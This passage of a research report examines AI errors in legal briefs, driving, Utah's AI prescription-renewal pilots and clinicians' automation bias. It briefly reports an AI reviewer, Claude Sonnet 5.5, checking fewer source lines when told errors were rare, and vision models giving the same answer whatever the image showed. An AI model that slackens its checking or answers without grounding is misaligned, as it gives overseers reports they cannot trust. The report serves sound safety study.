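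More computing time would probably catch some of the remaining errors. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, and reaching it accounted for over a third of the missed errors that the researchers examined. Most excerpts contained only a few citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000.

### When no case supports the argument

When the right authority doesn't exist or isn't among the documents a search returns, a reliable assistant would say so. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with 5,314 passages from court opinions. Each passage cited a case, but the description of what that case had decided was missing. The model had to choose the right description from five options or answer that none was correct.

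In 1,670 of the items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer. Six language models picked a description in 38% to 86% of these items. Most of the models were small and inexpensive, and the strongest current models might choose "none" more often.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong description in 30% of the items where none was right. But it answered "none" in 26% of the items that did include the right description, so a lawyer using it would often search for an authority that was already on the list.

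Combining two models worked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of items. The rate fell to 9.4% when the system accepted its answer only if a second model, pplx-decider, agreed, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For every 1,000 items, that is 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more unnecessary referrals to a person.

This is a very good trade-off if a wrong citation could end up in a court filing. But the remaining 94 errors per 1,000 are a problem because two models agreed on each of them. Real research is also less tidy than a multiple-choice question, and Demir's test covers only one way authority can be missing.

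### From invented cases to false quotations

In the best-known early failure, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. A search for those cases would have found nothing. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved a specialized legal tool and errors that were harder to find.

The lawyer in *Farris* represented a man who had pleaded guilty to drug trafficking and was appealing his sentence. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, a staff member uploaded court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel and used it to write first drafts of the briefs. The lawyer didn't check the drafts carefully enough, and the main brief misquoted and misrepresented earlier decisions. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that some of the quotations didn't appear in any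 legal authority.

The lawyer said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had never used it this way for an appeal brief (EDRM, *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?*). The court removed him from the case and denied him payment (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026).

Casetext, CoCounsel's original developer, advertised in 2023 that the tool "does not make up facts", a claim that Magesh and colleagues quote. *Farris* is strong evidence against taking that claim literally and shows that a specialized legal tool can still misquote real decisions. But one case can't show how often the current product makes such errors.

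Similar problems have appeared in cases other than *Farris*. In a February 2026 opinion, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit addressed a brief whose quotations, citations and assertions lacked support in the underlying cases. Demir mentions an October 2026 case in New York in which the author of several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

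### What the count of court cases can't measure

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026 and 2,203 by October 19, according to Demir. Of those 2,203 cases, 1,264 dated from 2026, and in 933 (42%) someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support.

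These figures still include many obvious errors as well as subtle ones. Of the 50 most recent entries at the end of May, 42 involved invented material, such as a case or legal rule that doesn't exist. Thirty-six involved a false quotation or a misrepresented authority, usually alongside something invented, perhaps because a person who doesn't check whether a case exists won't check what it says either.

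The database probably undercounts subtle errors, because it includes only those a court has noticed. Courts can easily spot an invented case, but they may take a slightly overstated holding for ordinary advocacy. The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Its 2,203 cases would be a high rate among 10,000 AI-assisted filings but a low one among ten million. The growth in cases could come from more errors, more use of AI, or judges learning what to look for.

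The database also offers little evidence about which tools are safest, because only six of the same 50 entries name a tool. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people caught with hallucinations were most often using chatbots, but that may be because chatbots are the tools most people use.

Counts also depend on what a tracker includes. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 cases in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Charlotin mostly leaves out unconfirmed allegations.

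People without lawyers accounted for 30 of the 50 entries. They often cannot afford a commercial legal database, and Liu and colleagues point out that the United States has no complete free alternative. Canada has one, CanLII, where anyone can look up a case, and a Canadian tribunal has described checking a citation there as "a simple search".

Lawyers and judges can miss errors too. The database attributes the hallucinations in one California case to both a lawyer and a judge, and the appeals court reversed the judgment.

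Most legal advice never reaches a court. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that the deadline to contest an eviction has passed, the tenant may move out. No judge will see the answer, so the error won't appear in any database of court decisions.

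## What changes when an AI system acts without a person checking first?

When an AI system acts on its own output, its mistakes take effect before anyone can correct them. If a draft note recommends renewing a blood thinner that the patient should stop, the doctor can delete the line. Once a pharmacy has handed over the tablets, someone has to find the error and reach the patient. A pharmacist, a sensor or the patient may still catch the mistake, but they have to do so in time:

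$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{correct}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

A bad prescription may take days to do harm. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 meters a second and needs roughly 14 meters to brake to a stop on a dry road. If a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead, the system has less than half a second to notice and start braking.

There is still little evidence on how VLMs perform without supervision in driving or prescribing. DriveBench tests how models answer questions about road scenes but doesn't test their driving, and doctors were still approving every prescription renewal seven months into Utah's pilot of AI prescribing.

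### How one false belief affects later steps

An AI agent repeatedly observes something, records what it believes, acts, and interprets the next observation using that record. Suppose an agent handling a prescription renewal misreads a 5 mg label as 50 mg. It checks for drug interactions at 50 mg, then asks the patient whether they are doing well on their current dose. The patient, who is doing well on 5 mg, says yes, and the agent records "stable on 50 mg". Each later step is reasonable given the misreading, and the record now seems to contain evidence for the wrong dose.

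This problem is in addition to the separate errors that accumulate over many statements. If each of $k$ later steps has an independent chance $r$ of exposing the mistake, it survives them all with probability $(1-r)^k$, which is 33% for $r = 0.2$ and five steps. But if all five steps rely on the agent's own summary, $r$ is close to zero and extra steps hardly help. Checking the original label or the pharmacy's record helps much more.

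A robotaxi accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the same pattern. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car's software, a conventional driving system rather than a VLM, wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

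### Answering questions about a road the model can't see

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench to test whether VLMs base their answers about driving on the camera image. They asked 12 models what nearby vehicles were doing, what would happen next, and what the car should do. They repeated the questions with images degraded in 15 ways, including fog, water on the lens and a failed camera, and then with black images.

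The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving. There were three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

| | Clear image (%) | Black image (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 93.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

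GPT-4o did as well without the image as with it. The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the frame, which was apparently enough for a decent guess. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score without the image, much as models did on the medical benchmarks.

Milder damage hardly changed most models' scores, while people's accuracy fell considerably. The models' steady scores aren't good evidence of robustness, because a model that scores the same with a black image probably wasn't using the clear one much either. The sharp drops at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret because the accuracy figures don't separate refusals from wrong guesses. Declining to answer is what a car needs, but if those models guessed wrong, they were no safer than GPT-4o.

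The models had some ability to recognize the damage, but they rarely mentioned it unless the question did. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 types, by up to 14.3 points. Models became more likely to reply that they couldn't tell how an object was moving because the camera had failed. A car's software can mention the damage only if something else has already detected it.

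A model may recognize that an image is damaged and still not change its answer. LLaVA-1.5 was fairly good at identifying bad weather and motion blur when asked, yet it kept answering "going ahead" whatever the image showed. In the dataset behind DriveBench, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own next movement were "going straight", so a model that always gave that answer would score well but get every turn wrong. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions to prevent this.

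All the models tested in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The questions used single frames, and the researchers favored scenes that GPT-4o could interpret. The benchmark is good evidence that a sensible explanation of a road scene doesn't prove the model has seen it, but it doesn't measure how often a car using one of these models would crash.

Some vehicles now on the road use VLMs, though mainly alongside faster software. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto began adding one to customers' cars in 2024 to advise a quicker driving network. In late 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a VLM that helps its cars interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, while a separate component combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The DriveBench results are therefore more relevant to the VLM in these cars than to the whole system.

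### Utah's AI prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term conditions. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The system confirms the patient's identity and reads a photo of the medicine label.
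2. It compares the label with Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor.

The system can renew prescriptions only for the 192 drugs on an approved list, which excludes controlled substances. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor, so a person may still catch an error before the patient gets the drug.

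Utah has since approved similar pilots. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric prescriptions, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). All three pilots reduce human review in stages.

| Pilot | Doctor approves every decision first | Doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Later |
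| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% sample each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | Sample each week |

Doctronic's system was still in the first stage about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But the company told reporters in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The signed agreement is dated October 24, 2025 and lasts 12 months, so it would have expired in October 2026 unless the state extended it.

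Doctronic's results for the first five months come from a small sample that its own doctors reviewed. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would get neither doctor's approval.

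The 97% figure favors the system, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned. The second doctor would probably have questioned some of the other 655 too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, notes that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but disagreements with the system and disagreements between doctors may not have been equally dangerous.

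Legion must reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet the 98% threshold if Utah measured agreement the same way for both companies. Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires the company to report these rates, but the benchmarks for its three stages set no minimum.

The system declined to renew 28% of requests, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would spare some patients a needless delay, but it could also allow harmful renewals that the system would otherwise have declined, so the company would need to measure both kinds of error again after any change.

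Doctors also judged the renewals using information the AI had gathered. If a patient taking apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, forgets to mention buying ibuprofen, the system and the doctor could both approve a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. In May, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The state's presentation lists better use of health records and the removal of one drug among its changes to the pilot.

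In the first three months, neither Doctronic nor the public reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its system and doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most, though outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. A doctor had approved every renewal, so this record can't show how safe the system would be without that approval.

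The first stage is also small for a list of 192 drugs. Its 250 patients average about 1.3 per drug, and common drugs will take most of them. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) describes 250 reviewed decisions for each class of drug, which would be much stricter, but the agreement sets the total at 250 patients. In the final stage, a 10% sample would include only one in ten bad renewals on average, and a monthly review might not reach that one until the patient had finished a 30-day supply.

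*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes the safeguards as meaningful, while the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes episodic instead of continuous. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, partly out of concern that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This can happen without a hallucination, since each renewal can match the previous prescription perfectly. The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) pointed out in reply that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, but that doesn't address the concern about later stages. The limit on renewals without a new visit is a better answer if it is short enough for each drug.

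### Image readers that already work alone

For years, regulators have allowed some medical AI systems to read images without a specialist, but these systems do much less than a vision-language model. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87% of cases that were more than mild and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients.

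IDx-DR either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. It doesn't write a report, so it can't invent a finding in one. It still misses the disease in about 13 of every 100 affected patients, but the disease usually develops slowly, and the next screening offers another chance to find it.

ChestLink, which gained European certification in 2022, reports chest X-rays by itself only when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest. This could save a lot of work where most X-rays are normal, but if ChestLink misses disease in an X-ray and reports it as normal, a radiologist may never check it.

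### Safeguards for slow and fast decisions

The same kinds of safeguard appear in medicine and driving, but they have to work at very different speeds.

| Safeguard | Prescription | Driving decision in under a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow scope | Approved drugs and simple cases only | Approved roads, speeds and weather only |
| Independent check | Pharmacy records, interaction rules, a pharmacist | Radar, lidar and automatic braking |
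| Reversible action | Cancel the order or supply fewer days | Slow down early, before a collision is close |
| Safe default | Pass the case to a doctor | Brake, stop or pull over, depending on the surroundings |

Narrow scope works for both fast and slow decisions because the deployer sets the limits in advance. Nolla's system can choose only from preapproved treatments, so it can't prescribe an invented drug. It could still mistake another skin condition for acne, or mistake severe acne, which is outside its scope, for mild acne. Limits are more dependable when the system can enforce them without interpreting an image, for example by comparing a drug's name with a list or a car's location with a map.

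Independent checks also suit both slow and fast decisions, but a fast decision needs checks that are already running. Suppose a camera system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and radar misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100,000. If radar instead misses a tenth of the obstacles the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, the rate rises to one in 10,000. Braking whenever either sensor reports an obstacle catches more real obstacles but causes more false alarms, and sudden, unnecessary braking is dangerous on a highway.

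Most of the inference-time methods covered earlier are too slow to be the last check in a car. A VLM that generates 50 tokens a second needs two seconds for a 100-token answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 meters. Contrastive decoding and semantic entropy usually add to the delay. A prescription system can wait for ten samples and a database search, but in a car these methods are better suited to decisions that allow more time, such as choosing a route around roadworks.

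Reversing an action is mostly useful for slow decisions. A doctor can cancel a prescription renewal before the patient collects it, and a mistaken 30-day supply exposes the patient to a third as much of the drug as a 90-day supply. Nobody can reverse a collision, but slowing down early leaves more options. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter.

The safe default depends on the situation. Legion's system sends the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Passing a renewal to a doctor is usually safe, but only if the doctor responds before the tablets run out. A patient who suddenly stops taking apixaban has a higher risk of stroke, so refusing the renewal could also do serious harm.

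Stopping a car is reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous in the fast lane of a highway. Pulling over was the wrong default for the Cruise car because the software had misclassified the collision. The default action also has to start without waiting for the VLM to signal uncertainty, since the models in DriveBench seldom did so unprompted. A simple program can detect a black or frozen camera image within milliseconds and slow the car.

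## What can human reviewers realistically catch?

Human reviewers can catch most errors when they have a source to compare the answer with, but they catch far fewer when checking means redoing the work. In experiments, doctors, including radiologists, followed wrong AI advice about 25% to 80% of the time. Some would have made the same mistake without the AI. The other errors came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

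### When halving the error rate gains nothing

With $p$ for the error rate and $c$ for the catch rate, as in the formula for expected harm, the share of cases that end in an uncaught error is

$$\text{residual} = p \times (1-c)$$

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of cases end in an uncaught error. If a mitigation method halves the error rate to 5%, but reviewers relax and catch only 60% of errors, 2% of cases still end in an uncaught error.

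More generally, lowering the error rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ reduces the residual only if the new catch rate satisfies

$$c_2 > 1 - \frac{p_1}{p_2}(1-c_1)$$

Halving the error rate reduces the number of errors that get past reviewers only if the share they miss less than doubles. That share has the most room to rise among careful reviewers, because they miss few errors to begin with. Reviewers who catch only 40% of errors already miss 60%, which can't double, so halving the error rate always reduces the number that get past them.

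The catch rate can also fall when reviewers are as attentive as before, because mitigation may first remove the errors that are easiest to spot. If 60 of 100 errors are obvious and 40 are subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, they miss 34. A method that removes 50 of the obvious errors halves the total, but reviewers still miss 29, and their catch rate drops from 66% to 42%.

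*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the optimistic case for pairing people with imperfect AI. A hazard gets through only if both miss it, so a person who catches 80% of hazards and a tool that catches 60% should together catch 92%. This calculation assumes that their mistakes are unrelated and that the person looks just as hard when the tool is on. Experiments with radiologists suggest that the second assumption is often false.

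### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion on the screen

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

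| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct rating when it was wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI suggested a wrong rating. This group had only five radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), so its figure is the least certain.

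The drop from about 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm. The correct suggestions must have helped with the other mammograms, and the experiment didn't measure how radiologists would have rated the same images without any suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. This is reassuring about very experienced readers, but each group had only three readers.

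An AI's missed findings may be more dangerous than its false ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers the tool hadn't marked, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at slightly fewer points per second. On healthy images where the tool had marked something suspicious, they raised fewer false alarms than they had unaided.

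So if the tool misses 10 cancers, unaided readers would miss about three of them, while readers who see its output would miss about six. The 92% calculation would badly underestimate this danger. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than routine screening would, but it suggests that omissions pose an additional problem, because readers may search less carefully when the tool marks nothing.

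Reviewers who assess a case correctly can still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which breast imaging trainees saw some cases with a wrong risk estimate from a language model. Even when trainees gave the correct BI-RADS rating in these cases, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. A hospital that audited only the ratings would miss these errors.

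### Trained doctors who could have ignored the AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were subtle but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

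Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. If these averages cover all six cases and the planted errors affected only three, the loss averaged about 28 points per flawed case.

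Sánchez points out that every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether training helps. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also compares bad advice with good advice, and physicians with no advice might have scored below 84.9%.

People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second human reviewer may therefore help less than expected if they see the first reviewer's verdict.

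Reviewers can also fail to use correct advice. In the trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had consulted GPT-4, so lack of use doesn't explain the gap. Inexperience may have contributed, since more than half of the participants had used language models less than once a month before the trial.

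### Would they have made the same mistake alone?

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) uses a good method for separating automation bias from ordinary error. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI copilot listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background and the doctor saw nothing.

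| Copilot's main suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when visible | Matched it when hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors made the same mistake as the copilot 57% of the time when they could see its mistake and 40% of the time when they couldn't. Seeing it therefore accounts for perhaps 16 percentage points, and that difference could be due to chance ($P = 0.09$). Without the hidden condition, the whole 57% would have looked like doctors adopting the copilot's mistake.

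Showing doctors a suggestion moved them toward it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so they seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Their diagnoses still improved because the copilot was right more often than not. The share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 62.3% to 74.6% after adjustment.

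The copilot raised that share by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers judged difficulty by how unassisted doctors did in the same trial. Still, a hospital could reasonably offer such a tool for hard cases and leave it off for easy ones. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the copilot, so an independent trial would be useful.

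*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison between people looking for defects in video games with and without a VLM's help. When the VLM misjudged whether there was a defect, people with its help were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for people without it. When the VLM had also described the scene wrongly, the figures were 9.8% and 30.6%. A hallucinated description may make a wrong verdict more convincing, which is worrying for AI-written radiology reports, because they contain both a description and a conclusion.

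### Does an explanation help?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from text and scans. One group had no AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Any mistakes in the advice were GPT-4's own.

| Format | GPT-4 correct (%) | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnosis followed (%) |
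| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 | 25–31 |
| Five possible diagnoses, in order | 65 | 2.5 | 63–80 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 30 |

For the list of five, the percentages in the second and last columns refer to the top diagnosis. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify wrong advice. It did help compared with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis. Reasoning seems to have outperformed the single diagnosis mainly because GPT-4 was right slightly more often and radiologists accepted its correct answers more readily.

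The result for the list is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. But the percentages are based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, so one especially tempting mistake could change them a lot.

### Are rare errors harder to catch?

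Error rates in most of these experiments were far higher than a deployer would normally accept. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group of the Qazi trial contained planted errors, as did 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment. In practice, fewer cases would contain an error, so the average harm would be smaller. If an error lowers the score on the case it affects by 28 points, a system that is wrong in 4% of cases would lower the average score by only about one point. But reviewers may be more likely to miss each error, because people who rarely see errors stop expecting them.

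Psychologists have found this pattern in visual search and call it the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports the same pattern with mammograms. Mammogram readers found cancers in a laboratory set where half of the cases had cancer, but missed the same cancers when only 1% of the cases in what looked like ordinary work had cancer.

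The search experiments suggest that halving the error rate would still reduce uncaught errors, unlike in the extreme example at the start, where it gains nothing. The miss rate rose about fourfold as target prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. That is between five and six halvings, so the miss rate rose roughly 29% with each one. If reviewers of AI output behaved the same way, halving the error rate from 10% to 5% would lower an 80% catch rate to about 74%, and uncaught errors would fall from 2% of cases to 1.3%. Another experiment, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, suggests that the catch rate would drop even less per halving.

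That is a rough extrapolation from finding objects in pictures to checking fluent text. It also covers only the effect of rarity, and reviewers may relax further if they are told the system is reliable.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this second effect, but with an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts containing company financial figures and could look up one line of the original statement at a time. About 30% of the drafts contained errors. When the researchers told the model that only 3% did, it made 7.2 fewer look-ups per draft. In a separate test, it caught 32% of errors with one look-up, 48% with three and 100% with nine, so a reviewer that checks less can miss many more errors.

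No published trial appears to have varied a language model's error rate and measured how many errors people catch. People may check less carefully as models improve, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Warnings, evidence and independent judgment

The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from a second trial by the Pakistani team. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed a rating for each recommendation, as a number and a red, amber or green signal, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

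Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is a substantial gain from something a hospital could add to its software, but the trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. Three other models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher inserted, but they are less likely to detect one that language models tend to make, because different models often share mistakes. When the models share a mistake, the light could turn green for a wrong answer and make the physician more confident in it. Testing the same cues on natural errors would show how serious this problem is.

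Another approach is to give reviewers evidence instead of a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true. One form of assistance, search results and a list of evidence, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on statements the AI had judged correctly. It made no significant difference on those the AI had judged wrongly. Links to sources can therefore help without increasing automation bias, if people open them and the sources are relevant to the claim.

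In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants relied too much on the AI when they were shown its answer. On questions where the AI's confidence was low, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Even when they rejected a wrong suggestion, they reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Participants didn't show the same overreliance when they answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answer.

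It should also help if reviewers form a view before seeing the AI's output, because this keeps the two judgments independent. The eye-tracking study supports this indirectly, since unaided readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but helped little once doctors had formed a hypothesis. Deciding first may therefore make doctors better at catching the AI's mistakes but worse at using its good suggestions.

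Whether doctors see the AI's suggestions before or after forming their own view should depend on what the AI is for. If a doctor wants ideas about a puzzling illness, early suggestions make sense. If the doctor's job is to catch the AI's errors in reading scans, the doctor should read the scan and record a view first, and someone else should settle disagreements. This takes almost as long as working without AI, so a hospital may want to reserve it for high-risk cases.

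Urging people to think harder is less promising. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people reflect on an AI's writing plan. People who received prompts about the plan's assumptions judged it less accurately than people with no prompt, while "what if" prompts gave the best results. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a small mammography study, found no significant effect from trying to change radiologists' attitudes toward AI beforehand.

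Inserting known errors to keep reviewers alert may not help much. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases with known cancers was no better than having two people read each mammogram. Planted errors are useful for measuring the share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted errors must be realistic, and someone has to remove them before they affect a patient or client.

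### Looking something up or doing it again

A good review process separates claims that a reviewer can look up from judgments that the reviewer would have to make again. Sánchez observes that a radiologist can easily inspect a region that AI has marked, but that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Within one report, a radiologist can check "nodule in the right upper lobe" by looking at that part of the lung, but has to read the whole scan to check "no nodules".

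| Output | What a reviewer can look up | What a reviewer has to redo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical note | Whether the recording contains a stated symptom | Deciding what else the note should include |
| Treatment advice | The dose in a guideline | Deciding whether the guideline suits this patient |
| Legal brief | A quotation in the cited case | Searching for a controlling case that the brief leaves out |

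Review can work very well when the reviewer has something to compare the output with. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that clinicians in one simulation averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft, so good checking uses some of the time the AI saves.

Doctors vary widely in how much they edit AI-written notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of routine practice, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. A hospital can't use edits alone to measure what share of errors its doctors catch, because an unchanged note may be accurate and a heavily edited one may reflect personal style.

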